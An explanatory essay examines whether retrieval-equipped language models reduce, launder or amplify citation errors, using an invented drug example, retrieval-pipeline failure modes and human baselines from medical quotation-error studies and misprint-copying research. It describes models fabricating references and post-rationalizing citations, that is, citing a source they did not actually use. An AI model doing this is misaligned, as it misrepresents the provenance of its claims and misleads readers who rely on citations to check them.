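# Will retrieval-equipped models reduce or launder citation errors?

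## What counts as a citation error, and how a model comes to cite a source

A citation links a statement in one text to another text that is supposed to support it. Readers use citations to check claims, find earlier work and see who deserves credit. Authors often get them wrong, and researchers have been counting the mistakes in medical journals since the 1980s. Language models now write cited text too, and many search the web or a database before they answer and link to what they find. Such a retrieval-equipped model could compare every claim with its source, which human authors often fail to do. It could also repeat a source's error, and the working link would make the error look checked.

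### One sentence and its reference

Take an invented sentence about an invented drug:

> In a trial of 412 adults with insomnia, velorast shortened the time to fall asleep by nine minutes (Hartmann and Oyelaran, 2016, *Northern Journal of Sleep Medicine* 12, 233–241).

Suppose first that this paper exists and contains exactly this result. The citation is then correct.

Writing 2019 instead of 2016 in a reference, or misspelling a cited author's name, is a bibliographic error. It usually delays the reader by a few minutes, since the remaining details still lead to the paper. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, call such technical errors "citation inaccuracy" and use "quotation inaccuracy" for cases where the citing author misrepresents what the source says.

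If Hartmann and Oyelaran never wrote such a paper, the reference is non-existent; some writers call it a ghost, phantom or hallucinated reference. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) distinguishes non-existent references from badly garbled ones by checking whether the details, though wrong, still lead to a real publication. The same study warns that "hallucination" has become an umbrella term for metadata errors, untraceable references and misattributed findings. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay lists ways that people create non-existent references without AI, including typing errors that spread, careless copying, and merging two similar papers into one that nobody wrote.

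A quotation error is harder to spot because the paper exists and the reference gives its details correctly, but the sentence citing it misstates what it says. The error is major if the source does not support the claim at all, for instance because Hartmann and Oyelaran tested velorast against anxiety and never measured sleep. It is minor if a detail is wrong, such as 421 adults instead of 412. Baethge and Jergas give a real example of a minor error from an early study by De Lacey and colleagues: an author wrote of "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

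These grades capture how bad a misstatement is but not what went wrong. For that, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort errors by form, with eight named categories and a ninth for whatever does not fit. On the velorast trial the eight might look like this:

| Category | What the citing author writes |
|---|---|
| Numeric error | Velorast shortened the time to fall asleep by 19 minutes. |
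| Opposite | Velorast did not shorten the time to fall asleep. |
| Entity error | Velorast helped 412 adults with depression to fall asleep sooner. |
| Tortured phrase | Velorast abbreviated the slumber-arrival idleness. |
| Over-generalization | Velorast helps people of all ages with sleep disorders. |
| Over-specific | Velorast shortened the time to fall asleep in women over 60. |
| Partial evidence | Velorast shortened the time to fall asleep and sharpened memory the next day. |
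| No evidence | Velorast lowers blood pressure. |

The form of an error doesn't determine its severity. A numeric error can turn nine minutes into ten or into ninety. Liu and colleagues also collected published examples. In one, researchers justified holding three focus groups by citing studies that supposedly recommended this number, but the cited paper had only counted how many groups other researchers held. In another, a sentence about organic materials in electronics cites a paper on moth pheromones that the researchers had probably never heard of. A fault in the mechanism that resolves DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers, led thousands of unrelated studies to cite the moth paper. This technical fault produced what any reader would class as a major quotation error, so the line between bibliographic and quotation errors is not always clear.

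The author may have taken the nine minutes from a 2021 review article without opening the trial, and cited the review. This is a secondary quotation. Many researchers in the field count it as an error, and Baethge and Jergas list their reasons: the reader does not find the claim in its original form, the credit goes to the reviewers instead of the people who produced the data, and secondary quotations are themselves often wrong. But if the review states the claim plainly, checking the citation against the review would reveal no error.

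Finally, suppose every detail is right and the sentence matches the paper, but Hartmann and Oyelaran made up their data and the journal retracted the paper in 2018. The citation is correct but gives no reason to believe the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note that a language model's answer can likewise be wrong while its citation is correct, because the cited document contains false information. Since the claim and the source agree, detecting this error requires information from outside the source, such as a retraction notice or a conflicting trial.

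### From a question to a reference

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing from all the text so far which token is likely to come next. Whatever it can state without searching comes from numerical parameters set during training, which researchers call parametric memory. If asked for a source on velorast, it therefore produces text in the form of a reference. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that this is easy because academic references follow rigid templates, which a model can fill whether or not a matching paper exists. Each part looks right by itself. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes patterns such as real journals paired with titles they never published, surnames from the right field recombined into new author lists, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. A model citing from memory can therefore introduce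 wrong details, non-existent works and misstated findings in a single step, with no document to check them against.

A retrieval-equipped model sometimes searches before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it can draw on stable knowledge, such as established facts. It could do either when asked about an old, well-known trial. If the model does search, it writes a query, which limits the sources it can find. For example, if a user asks about velorast in teenagers and the query omits the age group, the search returns trials in adults, and the model may over-generalize from them. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, call dropping a condition in this way "restriction neglect".

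The query goes to an index, which may cover a curated database of papers or a large part of the web. Typically, the system's builders have split the documents into short passages and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search returns passages whose numbers are close to the query's. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues show how the splitting can go wrong in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025). When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, their system missed the passage with the answer because that passage contained "the country" instead of "the Philippines". A passage with the nine-minute result could likewise lack the word "velorast".

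Flawed sources also enter at the search step. The index may contain the retracted trial without a warning, or the review without the trial. It may also list the right paper under the wrong year. Tay traces most of the small errors in academic search tools' references to the underlying databases. On the open web, a reference to a non-existent work can also get in, because a page that cites the work looks like evidence that it exists.

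Next, another model often re-ranks the results and passes on only the top few. Leung and colleagues describe a question that asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence. Their system retrieved both defendants' sentences, ranked one below the cut-off, and answered that the documents did not mention it. For velorast, a popular review might outrank the trial, which would make a secondary quotation more likely, or the retraction notice might fall below the cut-off.

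The surviving passages go into the prompt, the text that the model has available when it starts to write. How much text the model gets depends on the product. The search tool of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, supplies a title, an address and a snippet for each result. With the tool of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reasoning models can also open a page and search within it. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool have Claude write code that filters the results before they reach the prompt. A model with only a snippet is in much the same position as an author who has read only the abstract, because the snippet may leave out the sentence that restricts the finding to adults.

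The model then writes token by token, as before, but the text it continues now includes the retrieved passages. Most quotation errors are likely to occur at this step. The model can misread a passage, merge two of them, or rely on parametric memory even though the passages are in the prompt. Zhan and colleagues distinguish fabrication, where nothing the system retrieved supports the claim, from misattribution, where the cited document does not support the claim but another retrieved document may.

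The last step attaches the reference. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish two designs. In generation-time citation, the model writes the reference markers along with the text. In post-hoc citation, it drafts the text first, and a separate pass adds or checks the references. Some systems let the model write only a short label, such as R1, which ordinary software then replaces with the stored title and link. This leaves little room for invented references, but the model can still put R1 beside a claim that it took from R2. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a related feature that splits the user's documents into sentences so that a claim can point to an exact passage. Anthropic guarantees that the passage exists, but not that it supports the claim.

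The text displayed with a citation may support only part of a claim, as a sample answer in Anthropic's guide to web search shows. Claude states that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The tool displays only about the first 150 characters of Shannon's Wikipedia article as evidence, and this excerpt includes the date but not the town. A reader would have to open the page to confirm the town, and a program that checked the claim against the displayed text alone would have to call it partly unsupported.

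Deep research agents, which write long cited reports, run this sequence many times. They plan, search, summarize, and use the summary to plan again. Zhan and colleagues use "propagation" to describe how a claim that the agent got wrong in an early round can become the premise of later searches. Several paragraphs of the final report may then rest on that claim, even though their references are real.

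### Support and faithfulness

A model can cite a source that supports its answer without having used that source to produce the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their example, someone asks a retrieval-equipped model for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" from parametric memory and cites a retrieved passage that says Berlin is the capital.

Support is a relation between two texts, and anyone who can read both can check it. Faithfulness concerns how the claim came about: the model derived it from the source it cites. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, phrase the contrast as a pair of questions, "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" Wallat and colleagues offer a formal definition. Let *s* be a statement and *A* the set of documents that the model retrieved. The citation of a document *a* for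 *s* is faithful if

1. *a* belongs to *A*,
2. *a* supports *s*, and
3. *a* had a causal impact on *s*.

Their definition therefore makes support a requirement for faithfulness. The two should arguably be kept separate, because a model can derive a claim from a source by misreading it. If the trial gives a figure of nine minutes and the answer says nineteen, the claim came from the trial, but the trial does not support it. The literature uses these terms loosely. Tay, for example, uses "citation unfaithfulness" to mean that a real work does not support the claim, which is a quotation error.

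A cited source can support an answer without being where the model got it. This does not matter to someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany, but some uses depend on what *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) calls the reference marker's "promise about provenance". A model that answers first and looks for a matching passage afterwards will do the same when its memory is wrong, and it may accept any passage that contains the right word. In the Berlin example, it could cite a document about the city's night-life. Correcting the source also won't change an answer that never depended on it. Faithful and post-rationalized citations look identical in the finished text, so testing for faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself.

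### What "reduce", "launder" and "amplify" mean

Retrieval-equipped models reduce citation errors if a smaller share of their citations is wrong than in comparable human writing, under the same definition of an error. Baethge and Jergas prefer to count quotations, meaning each use of a source in the text, because authors often cite the same reference more than once and a count per reference may inflate the error rate. Because a model could look accurate by citing very little, evaluators report both citation precision, the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall, the share of claims needing a source that are supported by their citations. Saxena and colleagues instead define recall as the share of the citations in a reference answer that the system also produces. Each kind of error also needs a separate count, since a system might stop citing non-existent references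 but make as many quotation errors as before.

To launder an error is to repeat an error from a source with a citation that makes it look checked. Some research on AI agents, such as *LaunderBench* (2026), already uses the phrase "citation laundering". A system with high citation precision can still launder errors, because the flawed source does support the claim and the citation scores as good. To measure laundering, researchers need to start with sources that have a known flaw, such as the retracted velorast trial, and count how many answers repeat the flaw without a warning. Let *e* be the share of claims in a system's retrieved sources that are false, and *p* the share of those false claims that it passes on. The laundered share is then *e* × *p*. Experiments with selected flaws estimate *p* but not *e*, which depends on the index and on what people ask, so *LaunderBench* states that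 its data cannot show how common laundering is on the open web. Human authors also have an *e* and a *p*, so evidence that a model launders some errors does not by itself show that it is worse than they are.

A model amplifies an error when the error appears more often in its answers than in its sources. For example, 2 in 100 pages about velorast might repeat the retracted result. If 2 in 100 answers also repeat it, the model has passed the error on at the same rate; if 10 do, the model has amplified it fivefold. Ranking could cause this by sending every user to the same flawed page. So could a loop that Tay describes, in which somebody publishes a text with a non-existent reference, a model finds the text and repeats the reference, and another source then seems to support it. A tool that produces far more cited text at an unchanged error rate also produces far more errors in total. All of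 this can happen even if errors fall on average, since a system could misstate fewer trials than human reviewers do and yet spread one retracted trial to more readers than the reviewers reached.

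## How often medical papers misstate their sources

Whether a model reduces citation errors depends on how many errors human authors make, and researchers have measured this far more often in medicine than in other fields. The estimate with the largest sample comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas, which pools 46 studies from 14 countries, covering 32,074 quotations that appeared between 1984 and 2022. On average, 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). The rate was 8.0% for major errors, 7.8% for minor errors and 5.3% for secondary quotations. These three rates add up to more than 16.9% because all 46 studies gave a total, but only 36 gave figures for major and minor errors, and only 18 for secondary quotations.

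### How a checker decides

The basic method goes back to *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?* by de Lacey, Record and Wade (1985). They took the first 1984 issue of six journals, marked every passage that quoted or summarized another author's work, and drew 50 references at random from each issue. One of two doctors compared each passage with the original source and sent highly specialized passages to an expert. They graded the passages as precisely correct, trivially wrong, slightly misleading, or seriously misrepresenting the source. They found errors in 15% of the references, with misleading errors in 12% of the references.

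Most later studies use only two grades, major and minor, so "minor" covers errors that De Lacey and colleagues graded separately as trivial or slightly misleading. On their scale, writing "42 patients" for 42 abscesses in 40 patients was a trivial error, since the reader still learns roughly how large the sample was. Another author wrote that blood flow to the placenta "is maintained" after a dose of hydralazine, a drug that lowers blood pressure. In the source, 10 mg increased the flow, but 20 mg decreased it once arterial pressure fell below a critical level. De Lacey and colleagues called this slightly misleading, so it would also count as minor today, though the difference might matter to a doctor choosing a dose. Their example of a major error is a letter about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, which cited a paper on rehabilitation after brain injury that never mentioned the syndrome.

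They also traced a secondary quotation back to its origin. An author had written that in the mid-1960s an estimated 6–9% of all pre-school children poisoned themselves. The cited paper, from 1965, had taken the figure from an earlier study of children aged one to four in one urban population, over twelve months in 1957–8. The author gave the figure without the original study's place, period or exact ages.

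Some cases depend on how strictly the checker reads. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), the predecessor of the 2025 meta-analysis, Jergas and Baethge discuss sentences of the form "for a long time psychiatrists have debated" some question. Strictly, such a sentence needs a source on the history of the debate, but in an earlier study Baethge had accepted as sources papers that only took part in it.

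To measure how well two checkers agree, researchers use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of quotations on which the two checkers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each finds an error. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Seven of the 46 studies reported a kappa, and the average was 0.73. Suppose two checkers each mark 17 quotations in 100 as wrong. By chance they would agree on about 72 of the 100 (0.17² + 0.83² = 0.72), so a kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on about 92. Both would mark the same 13 quotations as wrong, and each would mark another four that the other accepts, which is more than a fifth of the errors each one finds.

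Many of these disputes probably concern minor errors. The 2015 review found only one study that reported agreement by grade, and its kappa for minor errors was just 0.26. The rate of major errors is arguably more reliable than the total error rate, which people usually quote.

### Why single studies range from 5% to 46%

The confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0% describes the uncertainty about the average. Baethge and Jergas also give a 95% prediction interval of 5% to 46% for what another study might find.

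They calculate in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where the average of 16.9% becomes −1.59. The standard error of that average is only about 0.11, but the true rates of different studies vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.70. Taking both into account, a new study should fall within about 1.43 of the average, between −3.02 and −0.16, or 5% and 46%. Larger samples would hardly narrow this range, because almost all of the variation comes from differences between the studies rather than chance.

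These differences could come from the checkers or from the journals. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, suspect the checkers, since people disagree about how much simplification is acceptable. Mogull's (2017) comparison of two studies, in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, supports the second explanation. Two teams had examined orthopaedic journals at about the same time with similar methods, and their error rates, as Mogull recalculated them, were 34.2% and 17.9%. Yet their rates were similar for the two journals that both teams sampled, at 22.8% and 20.0% for the American edition of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and 15.8% and 16.2% for the British edition. The gap in the overall rates must have come mainly from the journals they did not share. Two journals with small samples are not conclusive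 evidence, but they suggest that some journals publish many more quotation errors than others.

A journal's error rate is only weakly related to its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal. Baethge and Jergas found a correlation of −0.25, which means that more prestigious journals tend to have slightly lower error rates, but impact factor explains less than a tenth of the variation.

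### Why the estimate fell from 25% to 17%

In 2015 the same two researchers pooled 28 studies and found an error rate of 25.4%. The later figure of 16.9% is lower because the denominator changed, so the drop doesn't show that citations have become more accurate.

Most of the early teams sampled references from the lists at the end of articles, counted the inaccurate quotations, and divided by the number of references. Because authors reuse references, in one extreme case 13 times, this ratio is not a true percentage. Mogull found four studies that reported the number of both quotations and references, with a combined 1,470 quotations for 888 references, or 1.66 per reference. He used this ratio to estimate the number of quotations in studies that hadn't reported it. The 15 studies he analyzed found 804 errors. Dividing by their 3,337 references gives 24.1%, and dividing by an estimated 5,535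 quotations gives 14.5%.

The 2025 meta-analysis makes a similar correction, applying a ratio of 1.56 to the 22 studies that had reported only references. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies this way, the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

| Estimate | Studies | Errors divided by | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | Mostly references | 25.4% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 of those 28 | Quotations, partly estimated | 14.5% |
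| Baethge and Jergas, older studies recalculated | The same 28 | Quotations, partly estimated | 17.0% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | Quotations, partly estimated | 16.9% |

Mogull's figure is also lower because he excluded secondary quotations where he could. He counted them separately, at 10.4%, on the grounds that nobody had checked whether their content was wrong. All 15 of his studies were among the 28, so his result is a reanalysis, not independent confirmation.

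The correction may go too far. Suppose a team checks one passage for each of 100 references and finds 17 errors, a rate of 17%. Multiplying the denominator by 1.56 lowers the rate to 11%, as if the team had checked 56 more passages and found no errors. According to Mogull, many teams recorded only one passage per reference, in some studies the worst one and in another the first. In the 2025 data, the 22 studies with an estimated denominator average 12.7%, while the other 24 average 21.5%. Undoing the correction would raise the 12.7% to about 20%, so the correction may account for most of the gap. Baethge and Jergas call their approach conservative. A human error rate of one in five would fit their data about as well as one in six.

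They also found no trend over time. The log-odds of an error changed by −0.002 per year (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.02). At those limits, a 17% error rate would fall to about 13% or rise to about 20% over ten years. The data therefore rule out a rapid improvement since the 1980s but are consistent with a slow one.

### Whether the rate holds outside medicine

*Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) checked 250 random citations from journals including *Science* and *Nature* and found errors in 25%. According to Times Higher Education, 12.9% of all citations were "impossible to substantiate", 8.5% were unsubstantiated and 3.6% were partially unsubstantiated. In some of the first group, researchers had written only that they used the same methods as another paper, which no reader could check. The 25% total is well above the medical average, but without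 the first group the rate is about 12%, which is below it.

Cumberledge, Smith and Riley (2023), in *Unverified History*, report an error rate of 24.27% for five leading history journals and think this is probably too low, because some of the field's citation conventions made checking difficult. In ecology, Jergas and Baethge cite a study of 306 references in which 7.2% did not support the claim, 11.1% were ambiguous and 5.6% were secondary quotations. In psychology, Marcus and colleagues examined briefs that the American Psychological Association had submitted to courts. According to *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025), 7% of the citations completely misrepresented the research and another 20% left out key qualifiers. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) reports a miscitation rate of 44.8% from a review of more than 1,400 papers.

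Studies that track citations of a single source can produce even higher error rates. Wakeling and colleagues mention a commentary that criticized a scale used to judge the quality of studies in systematic reviews, yet 98% of the indirect quotations of the commentary presented it as supporting the scale. Baethge and Jergas excluded single-source studies from their average because researchers often choose such sources after noticing that people misquote them.

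These rates are hard to compare across fields because different teams produced them using different rules. Wakeling and colleagues avoided this problem by asking authors in every discipline the same questions. Each author saw a real passage that cited their own article, and 16.6% of the 2,648 respondents did not consider the citation appropriate. The rate ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but the differences were not statistically significant. However, only about 2% of invited authors responded, and four in five respondents worked in the life or health sciences. With just 98 engineers, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. It is better evidence for a rate of roughly one in six across science than for equal rates in every field.

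### What a machine's error rate can be compared with

Whether a model appears more accurate than human authors can depend on which estimate of human error it is compared with. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a tool for checking citations, uses Mogull's 14.5% as the human rate. A model that misstates its source in 18% of citations would be worse than human authors by that figure, but better by the 2015 figure of 25.4%. A rate of 18% is also well inside the range that a new study of human authors might find.

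The medical figures are most useful as a baseline for citation precision, but the comparison has to treat partial support the same way for humans and models. Wakeling's respondents also said how far their article supported the statement that cited it. The article was unrelated to the statement or contradicted it in 8.1% of cases, close to the rate of major errors in medicine, and supported it only partially in another 29.5%. The human error rate is therefore 8% if only a complete lack of support counts, 17% if the cited author decides what is appropriate, and 38% if anything short of full support counts. An evaluator who applies the strictest rule to a model but quotes 16.9% for humans makes the model look worse next to humans than it is.

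Baethge and Jergas note that none of their 46 studies measured how often authors leave out a needed citation, so there is no human baseline here for citation recall. The medical rates don't measure laundering, and they can't serve as a baseline for non-existent references either, because the 2015 review removed references with untraceable sources from the denominator.

Most of the studies examined research articles in peer-reviewed journals, whose authors were usually writing about their own field. These data don't show how often a person would misstate sources when answering a patient's question from web pages, as a model might be asked to do. A fair comparison needs human and machine texts on the same questions, and checkers who apply one set of rules without knowing who wrote what. Purely human texts will become harder to find. The quotations in the meta-analysis end in 2022, and Baethge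 and Jergas suspect that their estimate is "among the last largely unafflicted by AI".

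## Copied misprints and the claim that most citers do not read

An author who misstates a source may have misread it or never opened it. Quotation error rates can't separate these cases, because a checker sees only the finished sentence. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002) tried to measure non-reading by looking for references in which different authors had made the same typing error. They concluded that only about 20% of citers read the original.

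### From 196 misprints to one reader in five

Their example was a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations in the database of ISI, a company that indexed scientific papers. Of those citations, 196 had the wrong volume, page number or year. They contained only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Since 78 authors are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred that most of them had copied the reference from another paper's reference list.

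Their estimate uses five quantities:

- *N* is the number of citations (4,301 in the later papers).
- *T* is the number of citations with a misprint (196).
- *D* is the number of distinct misprints (45).
- *M* is the probability that a citer makes a new misprint.
- *R* is the share of citers who take the reference from the original paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury call these citers readers.

The simplest version treats everyone who repeated an existing misprint as a copier, which makes *T* − *D* = 151 copiers. The other 45 made mistakes that nobody had made before. With no evidence against them, they count as readers:

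*R* ≈ *D* / *T* = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

This is generous, since a copier can mistype a reference too. A later restatement, *Theory of citing* (2011), avoids the problem by using misprints as tags that show how references spread. It assumes that readers and copiers are equally likely to make a new misprint, and that authors copy a misprinted reference as often as a correct one. After its first appearance, the average misprint turned up again

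*n* = (*T* − *D*) / *D* = 151 / 45 ≈ 3.4

times, counting copies of copies. If correct references spread in the same way, each citation taken from the original leads to about 3.4 copied ones. Citations taken from the original then make up 1 / (1 + 3.4), or 23%, of the total. The number is the same as before, but it no longer depends on giving 45 people the benefit of the doubt.

The figure of 3.4 misses copiers who made a fresh misprint of their own, because their reference no longer matches the one they copied. Estimating *M* as *D* / *N*, or about 1%, and correcting for these copiers gives

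*R* = (*D* / *T*) × (*N* − *T*) / (*N* − *D*) ≈ 0.22

The full model is stochastic, meaning that it adds citations one at a time according to fixed probabilities. Each new citer finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original. With probability *R* the citer consults the original, and with probability 1 − *R* the citer copies the reference as it stands. In either case a new misprint slips in with probability *M*. On average, each new citation therefore raises the number of misprinted citations by

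d*T*/d*N* = *M* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *M*) × *T*/*N*

The first term is the chance of a new misprint. The second is the chance that the citer copies a reference that is already wrong and makes no new mistake. If the share of misprinted citations has levelled off, solving for *R* gives 22% again. But the first citation was presumably correct, and misprints take time to spread. If the share was still rising in 2002, it takes more copying to explain 196 misprints by then, and the estimate of *R* falls to 17%. The "about 20%" in the abstract is a round figure for these results.

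Simkin and Roychowdhury (2005), in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, extended the work to twelve well-known physics papers. They simulated the model with values of *R* from 0 to 0.9 and counted how often each value produced the actual number of misprints. The median estimates of *R* for individual papers ranged from 10% to 49%. If *R* is the same for all twelve papers, the median estimate is 18%, with a 95% probability that *R* is below 34%.

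### Objections to the equations

The first problem is that some of the misprints were in the database but not in the citing papers. Stegmann (2002), in a mailing-list reply also called *Read before you cite!*, searched for the most common one, which gives the page as 118 instead of 1181. He could open five of the papers that the database listed with this misprint. Two contained it, but three had cited the page correctly, so the error must have arisen in the database. Five papers is a very small sample, but Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 misprinted citations against the citing articles and found that 16 of them (18%) were correct there. They considered this much noise acceptable.

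A second problem is that someone who once typed the wrong page number may reuse the same reference for years, and so may their co-authors. For the Kosterlitz paper, Simkin and Roychowdhury found 39 repeats of this kind.

Two people can also make the same slip by chance. The 2002 paper put the probability of this at one in 10,000, using a four-digit page number with one wrong digit as its example. That is a mistake, because changing one digit of a four-digit number gives only 36 possibilities. The 2005 paper improves on this by counting more than fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. If each had a probability of one in fifty, the most common should have appeared about 4 times among the 196 misprints, but it appeared 78 times. That misprint drops the last digit of 1181, which may well be an easier slip than most, but it would have to account for 40% of all slips to explain the data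 without copying.

The table shows how much these points affect the estimate for the Kosterlitz paper. The last four rows apply each change to the simple ratio *D* / *T*.

| Calculation | *R* |
|---|---|
| Simple ratio, 45 / 196 | 23% |
| Allowing for copiers' own misprints | 22% |
| Allowing for misprints that are still spreading | 17% |
| Simulation | 15% |
| Removing repeats by the same authors | 29% |
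| Removing 18% of the misprints as database errors, all of them repeats | 28% |
| Removing both, if they don't overlap | 37% |
| Leaving out the commonest misprint | 37% |

There is no good reason to leave out the most common misprint, since the model predicts that a few misprints will become very popular. But the last row shows how much the estimate depends on one wrong page number. The model also assumes that citers copy from all earlier papers with equal probability. Real authors probably copy more often from well-known reviews, so a misprint in one popular review could spread much further than the model predicts. An estimate from a single paper is therefore unreliable. Using all twelve papers helps, and Simkin and Roychowdhury found that the differences between them are no larger than chance would produce if *R* were 20% for all.

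*How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), reports that a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 20% was too low an estimate of the share of citers who read the papers they cite. He put it at 50%, which would still mean that half of all citers copied the reference. The item includes no explanation of how he arrived at this figure.

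### Copying a reference and reading the paper

The more serious objection concerns what *R* measures. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that scientists copy references but denies that this proves they never read the paper. Its author had often read a paper one day and looked up its bibliographic details elsewhere on another.

Simkin and Roychowdhury had already tried to answer this in 2002. They argued that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so someone who had the original had little reason to copy. They also argued that anyone who followed a misprinted reference to the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. Both arguments assume that the citing author has the paper at hand when writing the reference, so they don't cover someone who read the paper in a library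 or as a student ten years earlier.

By 2005 the two had conceded that non-reading "can not be rigorously proved". They appealed to Occam's razor instead, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation, and went on using "non-reader" for anyone who copies. This doesn't settle the matter. Let *r* be the share of copiers who had read the paper. If everyone who took the reference from the original also read it, the share of citers who read is

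*R* + (1 − *R*) × *r*

With *R* at 20%, this comes to 20% if no copier had read the paper and 60% if half of them had. The misprints would look the same in both cases, so we can't use them to estimate *r*. The assumption that everyone in the other group read the paper may also be wrong, since an author can type the details from a paper's title page and read no further.

The authors changed their summary accordingly. In 2002 they said that about 20% of citers read the original, and in 2005 that "about 70-90% of scientific citations are copied" from other papers' reference lists. But the first version had already reached the press. New Scientist's *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* said that most scientists "do not bother to read the original", and ORI reported that four out of five citing authors had not read the paper. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a University of Groningen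 blog post that urges authors to read their sources carefully, still says that only about 20% of citers read the original. The post dates the study to 2002, but its reference list gives a different paper by the same two authors, from 2003.

The claim about copying holds, at least for famous physics papers cited up to about 2003, because copiers remain the majority after every correction in the table. The model does not support extending the claim to "scientific citations" in general. *R* applies only to people who found the paper through someone else's reference list, and the less often a paper has been cited, the more likely a citer is to have found it directly. Counting every copier as a non-reader, Simkin and Roychowdhury calculate that about four of the ten people who cite a paper with ten citations have read it. For the journal *Physical Review D* as a whole, they estimate that 33% of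 citers have read the paper they cite.

Authors sometimes copy more than the bibliographic details. The 2005 paper recounts a study by Hoerman and Nowicke, who traced a passage by the philosopher Ortega that two sociologists, Cole and Cole, had quoted with three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted Ortega, and six repeated all three distortions. Seven papers are a small sample, but repeated distortions are better evidence that an author didn't consult the original than a wrong page number is, because the mistakes are in the text the author was supposedly quoting.

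Errors can also survive when the citing author has clearly read the passage. Mindwise describes a test question from a 1986 book on statistical misconceptions. The question compares two groups of 20 people and gives the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, as 18 instead of 38. Four later publications, all by specialists in how researchers misunderstand statistics, reused the question almost word for word and kept the 18.

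Copying may also affect which papers become famous. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked at about 18,500 papers from *Physical Review D*, of which 44 had at least 500 citations. If every paper had the same chance of each citation, practically none would reach 500. They simulated scientists who cite five random papers and copy each reference in those papers with a probability of 14%. In this simulation, about 44 papers pass 500 citations, although all are equally good. The match shows that copying could greatly amplify small early differences, but it doesn't prove that copying is the cause, since any process that favours papers with many citations can produce a similar pattern. The count in the first report was over 24,000 papers, because the dataset listed 5,735 misprinted references as separate papers.

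### What authors say about their reading

Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019), in *Literature practices*, asked researchers how they select, read and cite sources, including whether they take shortcuts such as reading selectively and relying on secondary citations. Hoekstra also co-wrote one of the four publications with the wrong degrees of freedom. According to Mindwise, more than three quarters of the respondents admitted citing papers they had read only in part. Klitzing and colleagues found no clear relationship between these habits and academic work experience.

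The survey's three quarters and the misprint study's 80% measure different things, although the numbers are close. The survey counts people who read only part of a paper, and someone who reads only the results section of a trial can still report the results correctly. It also measures a share of people, while the misprint study estimates a share of citations. In the survey, a person who once cited a paper after reading half of it counts the same as one who always does. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) shows how much frequency can matter. It surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries about questionable research practices in general. Nine out of ten admitted to at least one in their recent publications, but the rates fell to roughly a third on average when the study also took into account how often people did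 these things.

A larger survey avoids this problem by asking about particular references. For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of 2015 papers in early 2018. They asked each author about two references in that author's own paper, and 9,380 authors answered about 17,154 references, mostly in 15 fields from oncology to linguistics. One question was how well they knew the cited paper, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.93 and the median was 3, according to the study's supplement. At least a quarter of the answers were 1 or 2, and at least a quarter were 4 or 5.

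These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that 80% of citers never open the paper, since at least half of the ratings were 3 or higher. The ratings could be too high, because respondents may flatter themselves and could skip references they didn't remember, which probably removed many of the papers they knew least. They could also be too low, because the survey came about three years after publication and people forget what they have read. Respondents also answered alone for work they had done with others, and may not have read a paper that a co-author had. Co-authors had added about one in ten of the references, and respondents rated their own knowledge of those about half a point lower.

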